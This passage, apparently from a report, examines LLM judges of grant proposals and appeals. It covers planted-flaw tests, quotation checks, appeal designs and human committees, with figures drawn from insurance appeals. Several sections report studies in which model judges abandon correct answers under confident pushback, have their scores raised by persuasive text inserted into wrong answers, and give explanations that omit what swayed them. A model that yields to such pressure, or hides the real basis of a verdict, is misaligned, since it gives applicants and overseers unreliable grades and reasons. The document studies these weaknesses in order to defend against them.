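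The council used more than seven times as many tokens as the single pass and did no better. Its final score came from one run by the chair rather than an average, which may explain why having five reviewers didn't make the scores more consistent. The comparison is slightly unfair to the council because the researchers stopped its highest-reasoning runs a quarter of the way through to save time.

No method ever detected the unexplained acronyms. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* suggests that models infer the meaning from context and so don't flag them. Experienced EPSRC reviewers did complain about unexplained acronyms when they read sections of the original proposals. But some of the clarity flaws were very slight, such as deleting "in light of these findings" from the start of a sentence. Many human reviewers would not mention that either, and the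 study didn't test people on the damaged copies.

The high rate for fit with the call also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers changed the call, not the proposal. They think the model may have seen many similar calls in training, which would make an odd requirement stand out.

Two of the proposals came with their original expert reviews, so the researchers could also compare the topics that the experts and the models covered. The models raised detailed points of compliance, such as data protection rules and environmental sustainability, where the experts usually said in general terms that the ethical plans were adequate. EPSRC reviewers who rated individual comments tended to agree more with the models' praise than with their criticism. Even if each comment is valid, together the comments misapply the criteria in a subtler way, by giving minor requirements more weight than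 an expert would.

Six proposals and one small model can't show how well the best models of late 2026 would do. The comparison between methods will probably stay valid longer than the detection rates.

### One criterion at a time

The section-by-section method worked, which suggests giving the model smaller tasks. A funder can go further and run the model separately for each criterion, so that it never sees its own grade for originality when it grades the budget. Rao and Callison-Burch used this as their main method, citing earlier research that recommends it to guard against the halo effect. Separate runs won't remove the effect entirely, because the model still reads the same exciting introduction each time. Six runs per statement instead of one would have raised Purdue's bill from $25 to at most about $150.

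Evidence also suggests that a general request for a review is a poor way to find mistakes. *FLAWS* (2025) describes a 2023 study by Liu and Shah in which models were bad at finding flaws when they reviewed a whole paper, but better when the prompt told them to look for errors.

Splitting the rubric itself also helps. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a rule that each criterion should cover exactly one thing, and notes that the word "and" often marks where to split one. For instance, one criterion in Purdue's rubric is that applicants mention both their interest in science and their motivation to continue. Splitting it into two questions would show which part was missing.

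Current models seem able to handle many small criteria. In the Belgian entrance examination, Schaus and Ronval checked how often Gemini 3.8 Flash awarded each of 94 criteria across four papers, and the rates ranged from 3.4% to 92.7% of candidates. So the model wasn't just forming a general opinion and ticking every box, but these figures don't show that it ticked the right ones.

The main drawback of splitting the task is that contradictions often lie between sections. A budget for two researchers contradicts a work plan for five, but each looks fine alone. A funder that does this therefore needs another run in which the model checks the full application only for contradictions.

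### A quotation for every grade

The prompt can require the model to copy the passage that supports each grade. A simple program then searches the application for that passage, ignoring differences in spacing and line breaks. If the passage isn't there, the program discards the grade and runs the model again. If the second attempt also fails, a person reviews the case.

Aggarwal and colleagues call the required quotation their most valuable choice for human review. This is the office's own judgment, and they didn't compare results with and without quotations. A program can also check every quotation in the pool in a few minutes, far faster than Purdue's coordinator could.

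An exact match proves that the words are in the application, but the model may still have quoted selectively. It could cite a plan to recruit 200 patients as proof of a large enough trial, and overlook a later paragraph where the applicants write that only 60 are available. A person has to judge whether the quotation justifies the grade, and should see the surrounding text.

Quotations also can't support a claim that something is missing. When a model writes that a proposal has no data management plan, there is no passage to quote. A keyword search is a good check on such claims. If the words "data management" appear on page nine, the program can send that page back to the model or to a reviewer before the grade counts. The search will miss a plan that uses other words, but it takes almost no computing time.

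### Allowing the answer "not found"

A model will usually produce a grade if the prompt requires one, even without evidence. The Swedish prompt asked the model to score the applicant's competence, although the researchers had removed personal information and supplied only the project text. The British models also had to consider the team and budget without seeing those sections. In both cases, the correct output for some criteria would have been that the text didn't contain enough information.

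*Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, has a standard prompt that asks whether a submission meets a single criterion. The model can answer yes, no, or that it cannot tell. The prompt restricts the last answer to cases where the model really can't decide, presumably to keep the model from using it whenever a question is hard.

On the Swedish scale, a competence score of 0 meant "missing", so a model that found no information about an applicant could have given the lowest possible grade. It is better to record "not found" separately from the scores and have someone check the original file. If the plan is in an attachment that the software failed to convert, the mistake is the funder's. If the applicant left the plan out, the funder can apply its usual rules for incomplete applications.

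A sudden rise in "not found" answers is also a useful warning. If the model can't find a budget in 40 applications on the same day, the most likely cause is a broken file conversion.

### Worked examples

A description such as "very good" doesn't specify how good an application must be. Real applications with agreed scores give the model examples for comparison. Aggarwal and colleagues say that their examples significantly improved the match with human scores, but their comparison was informal. They also had to revisit the examples when they switched to a new version of the model.

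Rilke and Sliwka's study of job applications provides stronger evidence, although it tests comparison rather than worked examples. When GPT-5-mini rated each application alone, its grades differed from the intended quality by about 0.75 on average, and it gave most of the weakest applications a 2 or a 3. When it rated five at once, the error fell to about 0.51. Telling it to grade by fifths, without showing it other applications, reduced the error only to 0.68. Showing a model what a weak application looks like seems to help more than telling it how many to expect. The same model wrote and graded these applications, so the gain might be different with real applicants.

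Weak examples may be the most important ones to include. At Purdue, three OpenAI models differed by about 2 points or less out of 18 on statements that GPT-5.2 scored at 13 or above, but by an average of 4 or more on those it scored below 10, partly because the older GPT-4o was more lenient with weak statements. Human reviewers, by contrast, agree most about poor proposals. A funder that uses a model to remove the weakest applications is relying on the grades about which these models disagreed most. Aggarwal and colleagues plan to test whether adding more weak examples would help.

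### Testing the judge with planted flaws

A funder can run its own version of the planted-flaw study before a round opens. It takes about 20 old applications, makes several copies of each and changes one thing in each copy. Each change can target a particular failure:

| Change to the copy | Result if the judge works properly |
|---|---|
| Replace a key term from the rubric with a plain synonym | No grade changes |
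| Put serious errors in the budget | The budget grade falls and the others stay the same |
| Move the data management plan to an attachment | No grade changes |
| Delete the evidence for a claim but keep the claim | The grade for that criterion falls |
| Keep the summary but remove the controls from the method | The method grade falls |

Because grades vary between runs, the funder should grade each original and each copy several times and compare the averages. It should also read the comments on the originals, because a judge that criticises everything will find every planted flaw but will also report flaws in proposals that have none.

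The flaws need to be hard enough to separate good systems from bad ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Current models found the first set immediately because the errors were too basic, so the developers had to delete text as well as insert mistakes. A missing control group is harder to notice than a false statement because the reader has to know that there should be one.

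A larger model doesn't guarantee a better result. *ProReviewer* tested systems on 115 papers with one planted error each. Its own system, using a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), found 27% of the errors. Among the competing systems that used a model about 50 times as large, the best found 21%. The errors that the *ProReviewer* system missed most often included contradictory numbers and mistakes about cause and effect, so a funder should include both in its test.

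Different models also tended to catch different errors in the psychology papers, so a funder that uses several models should have a person check every serious flaw that any of them reports.

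## Letting a model grade the appeal

Planted flaws reveal some of a judge's weaknesses before a round opens. Once the results are out, applicants look for mistakes themselves, and they know their proposals better than any judge. A funder that used a model because it had too few reviewers may also want a model to handle the applicants' objections.

*Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (Aytutuldu, Yol and Akgul, 2025) describes how models at a Turkish computer science department graded about 850 exam papers from a programming course and then reviewed 185 appeals. For each appeal, the model received the question, the rubric, the student's answer, the first evaluation and the objection. The grade changed in 137 cases (74%), and the average for the disputed papers rose from 21.6 to 34.4 out of 100.

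These are rare figures on real appeals, but the researchers report no human check of the new grades. The first grades may have been poor. Some may also have been low by chance and would probably have risen on any second grading, or the model may simply have agreed with whoever complained. Regrading the same papers with an empty objection would have helped to separate these explanations. Of the 49 students who answered a survey at the end of the course, none thought the system better than human grading, and 43 did not want it used again.

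Human reviewers seem to change their minds less often. According to *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026), the overall score changed in 29.7% of reviews after the authors replied, usually by half a point. The comparison is rough, because authors can also reply to reviews they like.

### An overlooked letter

Suppose a researcher applies for money to test a hearing device in a hospital. The model judge gives her 2 out of 5 for partnerships because it found no commitment from a hospital to take part. She appeals, saying that the judge overlooked a letter of commitment on page 14. She may be right, or she may have forgotten to upload the letter.

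A funder could use a model in three ways:

- The same judge receives its own grade and reason again, together with her objection, and decides whether to change the grade. The Turkish system worked much like this.
- A different judge grades the application afresh, without seeing the objection or the first grade.
- A model checks whether the letter is in the application and whether the first judge's reason deals with it. It gives no grade, and a person decides the appeal.

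| Design | The letter is on page 14 | The application contains no letter |
|---|---|---|
| Same judge reads the objection | Probably raises the grade | May raise the grade anyway |
| Different judge grades afresh | Raises the grade if it detects the letter | Gives a similar grade, apart from chance variation |
| Model checks the passage | Finds the letter, and a person decides what it is worth | Finds nothing, and a person checks the original file |

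### When the same judge reads the objection

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, measured how often models abandon an answer when someone objects. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers selected cases in which another model had given a different answer. One of the two answers was always right, and the original was right about half the time. The researchers then presented the other answer in several ways, with these average results:

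| How the model received the other answer | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side with its own answer | 31% | 56% |
| As a user's objection with full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| As a bare answer, with a neutral request to assess it | 16% | 32% |
| As a flat assertion ("The answer should be C") | 76% | 93% |

The model had the same information in the last two rows, but it was more than four times as likely to abandon a right answer when the user sounded sure.

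The models corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they abandoned right ones, but appeals could still make the grades worse overall. Suppose 100 applicants appeal, and 30 of the first grades were wrong. If the judge responded as the models did to objections with full reasoning, it would correct 20 of the wrong grades and spoil 32 of the right ones. It would correct more grades than it spoiled only if more than about 40% of the disputed grades were wrong.

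Ordinary tests of self-consistency don't reveal this weakness. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini compare 100 pairs of chatbot answers. At most 1% of verdicts changed when the researchers repeated the question or neutrally asked for a second look. But 49% changed when they argued for the losing answer, and 74% changed when they claimed that experts disagreed with the verdict. Where the researchers knew which answer people preferred, 64% of the changes were for the worse. In another test, the challenge supported an answer chosen without regard to the verdict, and only 19.4% of verdicts changed. An appeal always opposes the verdict, so 49% is the more relevant figure.

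Some newer models are much less likely to change their answers under pushback. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked eleven models whether the behaviour in short moral stories was wrong, then had a scripted user push back. Claude Opus 5 held its position when it could answer freely. Compared with no pushback, GPT-5-mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly questioned the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more affected by mild questioning, which raised its rate by 22 points, than by the confident opposite view, which raised it by 13. A funder therefore has to test its judge with several kinds of objection.

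The models also yielded far more on stories where their answers had been divided from the start. Applications near the cut-off probably also get divided answers, and those applicants have the most reason to appeal.

On arithmetic questions, one model reworked the sum under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. Dutta and Moharir suggest that a judge should have to identify a substantive error before changing a verdict. Here, it would have to quote the hospital's letter, and a program could check the quotation. They did not test this requirement, but it should at least prevent the judge from raising a grade because of a letter that doesn't exist.

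Telling the judge to stand firm is riskier. *FIGS* (2026) reports the effect of a prompt that made models resist pressure from users. With the prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash did not agree with users who were right in 41.8% of cases, up from 5.5% without it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure rose from 0.9% to 25.5%. A judge with such a prompt might dismiss the researcher's claim even if the letter is on page 14.

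### Confident wording

A judge's score can also depend on how an applicant writes. For *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 conference papers in a confident and a hedged style, keeping the content the same. All six model reviewers gave the confident version the higher score more often than the hedged one, by a factor of 1.3 to 7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted the confident version but not the hedged one for 21% of the papers, and the reverse for 2.8%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 5.6% and 1.0%.

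Hedging seems to have hurt the papers more than confident wording helped them. All six reviewers scored the hedged versions lower than the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly higher. If appeals work the same way, an applicant who writes that the judge "may have missed" her letter could do worse than one who insists that the judge missed it, even if both cite the same page.

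Irrelevant persuasion can also raise scores. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, added persuasive sentences to wrong solutions to maths problems and had 14 models grade them. Average scores rose by up to 8%, or about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 5. That rise is small, but it could matter near a cut-off, where scores are close together. Saying that the judge had approved similar reasoning before had the most effect, and appeals to pity had the least. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion helped only partly, though GPT-4o often marked persuasive solutions down.

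Two studies of authors' replies to peer reviewers come closest to testing appeals. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, found that AI referees were swayed by confident replies that contained no evidence. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) tested the effect of making authors' replies incomplete, hostile or unclear, and in most cases the model that weighed the reviews then gave a higher score. Both results suggest that the models responded to something other than the merit of the reply.

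The judge's written reasons may not reveal what changed the grade. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) describes a test in which one of two answers was labeled "expert" and the other "unknown". Swapping the labels shifted GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first answer by 18 percentage points, but its explanations almost never mentioned the labels. Someone who read only the explanation of a successful appeal could easily miss that the applicant's job title had helped.

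### When a different judge grades afresh

A judge that never sees the objection can't be swayed by it, but it may repeat the first judge's mistake if it sees the first grade. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note that gave an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below the pass mark of 4, so it held no information about quality. Seven of the eight models still gave lower scores when they saw it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.7 points, and the share of texts it would have passed fell by 22 percentage points.

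The researchers also had GPT-4.1 check 441 cases from a system that screens messaging campaigns for prohibited content, all of which people had already labelled correctly. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of an earlier model's mistakes when it couldn't see that model's label, but only 11.3% when it could. In a separate set, the researchers deliberately showed it a wrong label, and it adopted that label in 10% of the cases it would otherwise have got right. A warning to ignore the history protected its accuracy on this set, but didn't stop the fall in scores when the researchers tried the warning on one of the 20 texts.

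Leaving the history out altogether is safer. On another of those texts, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.00 to 4.80 when the prompt merely described the text as a revision, so the new judge's prompt probably shouldn't mention the appeal.

Even then, the model grading the appeal may miss the letter, because models often make the same errors. Both judges will also miss the letter if the file conversion lost it, so staff should check page 14 of the original.

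Regrading also gives every applicant who appeals another chance to get lucky. If a rejected proposal scores above the cut-off in one run out of five, a single regrading gives its author a 20% chance of success, with or without a letter. Averaging several runs reduces this problem, but the researcher still gets a score instead of an answer to her question about the letter.

### Checking only the passage

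In the third design, the model has a narrower task. On the appeal form, the researcher names the criterion, copies the sentence she disputes from the judge's reasons, and gives the page or exact words that contradict it. An ordinary program then searches the application as it stood at the deadline. If she has paraphrased the letter, the model can find the passage and copy it for the program to check.

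Even fairly small models seem able to copy accurately. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had Gemma 4 26B list the points in each review and copy the phrase each point came from, and every phrase matched the text.

The model then compares the passage with the first judge's reason and reports whether the reason addresses it. It doesn't need the rest of the researcher's argument, so her tone is unlikely to affect the result. A person receives the page and the judge's reason side by side. If the letter is on the page and the judge's reason was that no hospital had committed, the person can see the mistake within a minute or two.

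The person also has to read the letter. The hospital may have written only that it would be glad to discuss the project, which is not a commitment. A judge that had read the objection might accept the researcher's description of the letter. If the search finds nothing, a person should open the original file in case the letter is a scan. If the researcher first sent the letter with her appeal, it doesn't count under rules like those of Eurostars.

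This design works only for objections that point to a passage. An applicant who believes the judge misunderstood her whole method may have no single page to cite. Another may object that the judge mentioned the letter but gave it too little weight. A person who knows the field needs to review both complaints.

### Sorting appeals without dismissing them

Models could still save staff a lot of time by reading hundreds of appeals in minutes and sorting them by ground, sending a claimed conflict of interest to an administrator and a disputed reading of the method to a specialist. A sudden rise in complaints about "not found" answers can also reveal a broken file conversion. The funder should then check every application, including those from applicants who did not appeal.

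But if a funder considers only procedural appeals, a model that classes an appeal as a difference of opinion has in effect rejected it. "The judge ignored our letter" and "the judge undervalued our partnership" may describe the same mistake, but only the first sounds like a factual error. A person should read every appeal the model would exclude for this reason.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of these designs on real grant appeals. Most of the experiments used quiz questions, chatbot answers or conference papers, with objections from a script or another model. Real applicants may be right more often, in which case a judge that gives in to objections would do less harm. Funders could compare the designs by running each one on appeals that people have already decided and counting how many of the successful ones it would have dismissed. They could also test how each design handles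 false claims by removing the passage an appeal cites from a copy of the application.

Until someone does this, there is little reason to let a model dismiss an appeal. If a model also made the first decision, the applicant might be rejected twice without a person reading the proposal. The time saved would be modest. At ten minutes each, one person could check the cited passages in 200 appeals in about 33 hours.

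## How to design a human appeal committee

A person can check in minutes whether an automated judge overlooked an applicant's letter, but many appeals need more judgment than that, and human reviewers make mistakes too. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on hiring software, warns that human review is "not a cost-free oracle". Human review counts for little unless the reviewers have the time, authority and information to correct the system. A funder should settle all three before the round opens, while nobody knows who will need to appeal.

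### Grounds for an appeal

Every applicant whom a model rejects should be able to appeal, even if someone checked the rejection. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues accept this for la Caixa's screening, although the foundation's ordinary eligibility check and peer review offer no appeal. The people who check flagged proposals read them only briefly. They also have an incentive to agree with the software, because they may have to justify overruling it.

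If no qualified person has judged the application, applicants have to be able to appeal on merit. The form should still ask for a specific complaint, because an open invitation to dispute the grade would bring in many appeals that give the committee nothing to check. An applicant who has no single passage to cite can explain in a few sentences what the judge got wrong about the application.

The complaint also determines who should read the appeal. *Governing AI-assisted evaluation in public innovation funding* (Almeida, 2026) separates formal eligibility, such as deadlines and mandatory forms, from a grey zone of interpretation between eligibility and merit. An administrator can handle a dispute about a deadline, but someone who knows the rules of the funding call should decide whether a trade fair counts as marketing.

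Applicants also have to know that they can appeal. In a health insurance survey by KFF, an American health policy organisation, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure (cited in KFF, *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*, 2026). A funder can avoid much of this confusion by attaching the appeal form to the rejection notice, with the grades and reasons already filled in.

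### What applicants should see

The notice should give the grade and reason for each criterion, the quotations that support them, and the cut-off. It should also state whether a person has read the application.

Specific reasons make mistakes easy to spot. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), an audit of private health insurers by the US health department's inspector general, describes a case like this. An insurer refused to pay for a drug because it lacked information about the patient's previous use of it, although the records were already in the file. A doctor can answer that reason with a page number, but couldn't do so if told only that the request failed the insurer's criteria.

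Statistical explanations are harder to contest. La Caixa's team calculates how its software would rate each section of a proposal alone, and how removing that section would change the rating of the whole proposal. In a published example, removing the section on ethical and social issues raised the rating. But there may be nothing wrong with that section, because the software has no criteria and only compares the text with earlier proposals. These ratings can help a reviewer decide where to look, but they give the applicant no claim to dispute.

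### Who should sit on the committee

The insurance audit is a good model for staffing because it used physicians, its most expensive reviewers, only for the cases that needed them. Experts in the billing and coverage rules reviewed all 430 cases in the final sample, and physicians read the 162 that depended on medical need. If a physician thought the treatment was necessary, or wanted advice, a panel of three physicians discussed the case and reached a joint decision.

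A funder could have an administrator check the cited pages, two specialists judge disputes about merit, and a third specialist decide when those two disagree. None of them should have written the rubric or run the model, because they would then be judging their own work.

People who have served on earlier panels may be too quick to reject unusual proposals. La Caixa's checkers had all served on its selection committees and knew what it usually funds. In a 2022 trial, they screened proposals alongside the normal review, without affecting its results. They chose to discard two proposals that went on to win grants, with two checkers agreeing each time. Both proposals were very different from what normally succeeds in the programme. The software had flagged only one of them, so the checkers can't have made both mistakes by deferring to a flag. A committee should probably include someone from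 outside the usual group of reviewers, who may be more open to an unusual project.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

Knowing the subject only partly protects against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

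| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists read fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the figures don't show how often a real product would mislead people. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals that also found wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below what people achieved unaided. The review also notes that people defer more when a recommendation is hard to check, and most judgments about originality are hard to check.

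People can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave physicians written cases to diagnose. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

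Hiring managers may make worse decisions when they overrule a test. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a 2018 study of 15 service companies by Hoffman and colleagues, in which managers who seemed to make more exceptions to a job test's recommendations hired worse workers on average. This is an association and, according to the review, doesn't show that less human discretion is always better.

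These results give less reason to defer to models on grants. In the British study of research council applications, the best model matched the reviewers' consensus less well than a single reviewer did, so an expert who overrules a model on a grant probably has a better chance of being right than those managers had. But a committee that changes grades on a hunch will add errors, so it should have to identify what the first judge got wrong.

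### Written reasons can make people less careful

The closest experiment to grant review took place at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects that tackle social problems. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 72 experts and 156 community screeners decide which of 48 real entries to a health competition should go on to the next stage. The reviewers made some decisions without AI, some with a pass or fail recommendation from GPT-4, and some with a recommendation and a written reason for it.

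Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry when they had AI advice. On subjective criteria, they followed the advice 12 percentage points more often when it came with a reason. Experts and non-experts responded similarly. These findings should worry an appeal committee, because every case it hears began with a recommendation to reject.

Following the advice more often did not lead to better decisions. A second paper on the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane et al., 2025), found that screeners made better decisions with either kind of advice than with none, but that written reasons brought no further improvement. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) reports that the project's latest paper found an improvement only from recommendations without reasons. According to *AI explanations may do more harm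 than good* (Wright, 2026), the written reasons led screeners to reject more entries that an independent expert panel thought should advance.

*Innovating with Generative AI* therefore suggests hiding the reasons from screeners altogether. A committee can't hide them from its members for long, because the appeal is usually about the reason, but members can form their own view before reading it. The experiment tested persuasive explanations but not short quotations, which may be safer because members can quickly check them against the page.

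The same paper proposes having AI write the strongest possible case for an idea before people score it, to counter people's tendency to dwell on risks. This might help a committee that otherwise sees only a model's objections. But the case for an application could be as persuasive and poorly supported as the case against it, so members should read it only after recording a grade.

### Judging before seeing the model's grade

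The order matters because a number that people see early affects how they interpret what they read afterwards. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people saw a high or low number either before or after reading background information, then estimated a quantity. Their estimates moved on average 51% of the way from that number to the true value when the number came first, and 68% of the way when it came after the information.

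If grades behaved similarly, and a model gave a 2 to an application that deserved a 5, a member who saw the 2 before reading the application would give it about 3.5. A member who saw the 2 after reading would give about 4. Since a number has some effect even when seen late, members should record their own grade before they see the model's.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis. On the findings where the researchers expected radiologists to agree most, the accuracy was:

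| | AI output shown first | Radiologist judges first |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Judging first seems to have given the radiologists some protection against wrong advice, but they did slightly worse when the advice was right. With so few radiologists, either difference could be due to chance. Judging first took about as long, averaging 191 seconds per image compared with 189.

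However, the radiologists who judged first rarely changed their minds after seeing the AI's output. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgments, although the AI was more accurate overall (94% against 90%). Some reluctance to change their grades is acceptable in appeal committee members, since the applicant has asked for an independent opinion. But members also overlook things, so if a member's grade differs from the model's by two points or more, the software could show her the model's quotations and ask her to explain in a sentence why she is keeping or changing her grade. The funder should save her grades from before and after this step, so that it can count how often members move towards the model's grade.

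Members of an appeal committee still know that the application failed, which could bias them. La Caixa's checkers had a similar worry and discussed reviewing proposals without knowing that the software had flagged them. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues replied that this would defeat the purpose of a quick check for reasonable doubt and create as much work as a full review. That is a fair answer for triage, but specialists who hear a merit appeal have to read the application properly anyway. A funder could therefore mix 50 appeals with 20 applications that passed and ask the committee to grade them all. The 20 would also show whether the committee grades more generously than the first judge.

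### How much doubt should change the result

At la Caixa, a proposal goes back into the competition if either of the two checkers has a reasonable doubt about removing it. The three-physician panels in the insurance audit had to reach consensus. The better rule depends on what a successful appeal gives the applicant.

As an example, take a funder with 1,000 applications and 200 awards. Its models reject 500 applications, 20 of them wrongly. If 30% of the wronged applicants and 10% of the other 480 appeal, the committee receives 54 appeals, of which 6 deserve to succeed. Two members read each one. Each member recognises a wrong rejection 80% of the time and mistakenly doubts a sound rejection 20% of the time, independently of the other member. The expected results are:

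| Rule | Wrong rejections corrected (of 6) | Sound rejections overturned (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| One member's doubt is enough | 5.8 | 17.3 |
| Both members must agree | 3.8 | 1.9 |

If a successful appeal leads only to a full review, the first rule is better because it saves two more good applications, though the funder pays for about 17 unnecessary reviews. If a successful appeal leads straight to an award, the first rule would waste far too much money, so both members should have to agree that the application would have been above the cut-off.

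La Caixa's results fit this pattern. Its checkers restored 65 proposals in the 2022 trial and the 2023 round. Only one reached the interviews, and none won a grant. If the restored proposals had been as good as the average, three or four would have won. The rule protects an occasional good proposal, but it mostly sends weak ones to review.

### What a successful appeal should lead to

The simplest remedy for a successful appeal is to admit the application to the next stage. If the funder hears appeals between triage and full review, applicants who win their appeals compete with everyone else and nobody loses an award. This requires a short appeal period and a committee that is ready to start as soon as the rejections go out.

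The funder needs to keep money in reserve for appeals that succeed after it has announced the awards. In the example, all six deserving appellants would have won awards, so a reserve of six would be enough on average. The number will vary between rounds, but ten reserved awards, or 5% of the total, would cover about 98 rounds in 100 if the committee upheld only deserving appeals. The funder could give any unused awards to the next applicants on the list.

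Re-ranking applicants after awards are made is the worst option, because it takes an award from someone who did nothing wrong. Re-ranking is reasonable only while all results are provisional and every applicant knows it. Automatic entry to the next round is better than nothing, but a project that depends on a particular season, partner or member of staff may no longer be possible by then.

### How many mistakes appeals find

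Even if the committee decides every case correctly, the appeals in the example reveal only 6 of the 20 wrong rejections, because the other 14 applicants never appealed. The success rate of appeals is also misleading, because 6 of the 54 succeeded (11%), while the models wrongly rejected only 4% of the 500.

A funder can also choose rejections to check at random. If it reads 100, it will find about four mistakes, which is fewer than it finds through appeals, for nearly twice as much reading. But the random sample also gives it a rough estimate of the error rate. If the sample contains four mistakes, the total among the 500 rejections could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to nearly 50. Combining random samples from several rounds would narrow this range if the model and rubric stay the same.

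The 100 rejections closest to the cut-off should contain more mistakes. If grades follow bell curves, a model that wrongly rejects only about 20 of this funder's 200 winners must correlate at about 0.7 with the full human process. About nine or ten of those mistakes would be among the 100. The committee could also read the rejections on which several judges disagree most. If mistakes cluster there as they did in Kohli's first test of nine judges, the 100 most disputed rejections would contain about seven mistakes.

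| Applications that people read | Number read | Wrong rejections found | Estimates the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 54 | 6 | No |
| Random rejections | 100 | 4 | Yes |
| Rejections nearest the cut-off | 100 | 9 or 10 | No |
| Rejections with most disagreement | 100 | 7 | No |

Checking rejections near the cut-off works well only if the model ranks applications well. With the much weaker correlation in the British study, a model would wrongly reject about 70 of the 200 winners. Only about 18 of those 70 would be among the 100 rejections nearest the cut-off, compared with 14 in a random 100. The funder would need a random sample of rejections to know whether its model ranked applications well enough.

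Checking a random sample of the model's exclusions is most useful when the model is worse than expected. The language model that Nagarajappa and colleagues tested in India excluded 715 proposals, including 175 that the selection committee wanted to keep. A random check of 100 exclusions would have found about 24 of these, more than enough to justify stopping the scheme before any rejections went out.

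A funder should therefore hear every appeal and read a random sample. If it has time, it can also read the rejections nearest the cut-off, but it must keep those results separate when it calculates the error rate. Appeals are still necessary because applicants can point out mistakes that a reader would miss in any sample.

### What health insurance appeals show

American health insurance has some of the best public records of appeals. Medicare Advantage consists of private plans within Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme, mainly for older people. Doctors often have to request a plan's approval before a treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers denied 4.1 million of these requests in whole or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers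 partly or fully overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials.

The error rate among all denials can be far below the roughly 80% overturned on appeal, probably because people with strong cases appeal more often. The HHS Office of Inspector General estimated from a random sample that 13% of the requests denied by 15 of the largest insurers in one week of June 2019 met Medicare's coverage rules. By contrast, insurers had overturned about 75% of the denials that were appealed between 2014 and 2016. KFF adds that some requests may first have lacked documents that doctors later supplied, and in those cases the first decision was reasonable on the evidence available. Many grant appeals don't allow new evidence, so fewer of them should succeed.

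The same records show that insurers denied 1.5 million requests in 2018 and overturned 86,193 of those denials on appeal, or about 6%. If 13% of denials were wrong that year too, appeals corrected fewer than half of the mistakes, even if every reversal was correct.

Success rates also vary widely between schemes:

| Scheme | Denials appealed | Appeals at least partly successful |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
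| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, 2024 | 0.3% | about 34% |

The last row covers plans that people buy through the federal insurance website, where the denials concern bills for care patients have already received. The schemes refuse different things for different reasons, so the table doesn't show which one makes the most mistakes. A low success rate could mean the first decisions were good or the appeal process was too strict.

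Among Medicare Advantage insurers, the success rate of appeals ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. A funder's success rate would be similarly hard for applicants to interpret on its own, so the funder should also publish the number of rejections, the number of appeals and the error rate in its random sample.

### Regrading everyone whom the mistake affected

A successful appeal may reveal a mistake that affected many other people. In one of the audit's cases, an insurer refused to pay a $108 bill for physical therapy. Its system should have sent such bills to a person but instead chose the wrong tax number, which made the provider appear to be outside the insurer's network. The insurer discovered the fault when the auditors asked about the bill, and then found 163 more payment requests that the fault may have affected. The HHS Office of Inspector General notes that system errors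 can do more harm than individual human errors because they keep producing wrong denials until someone notices.

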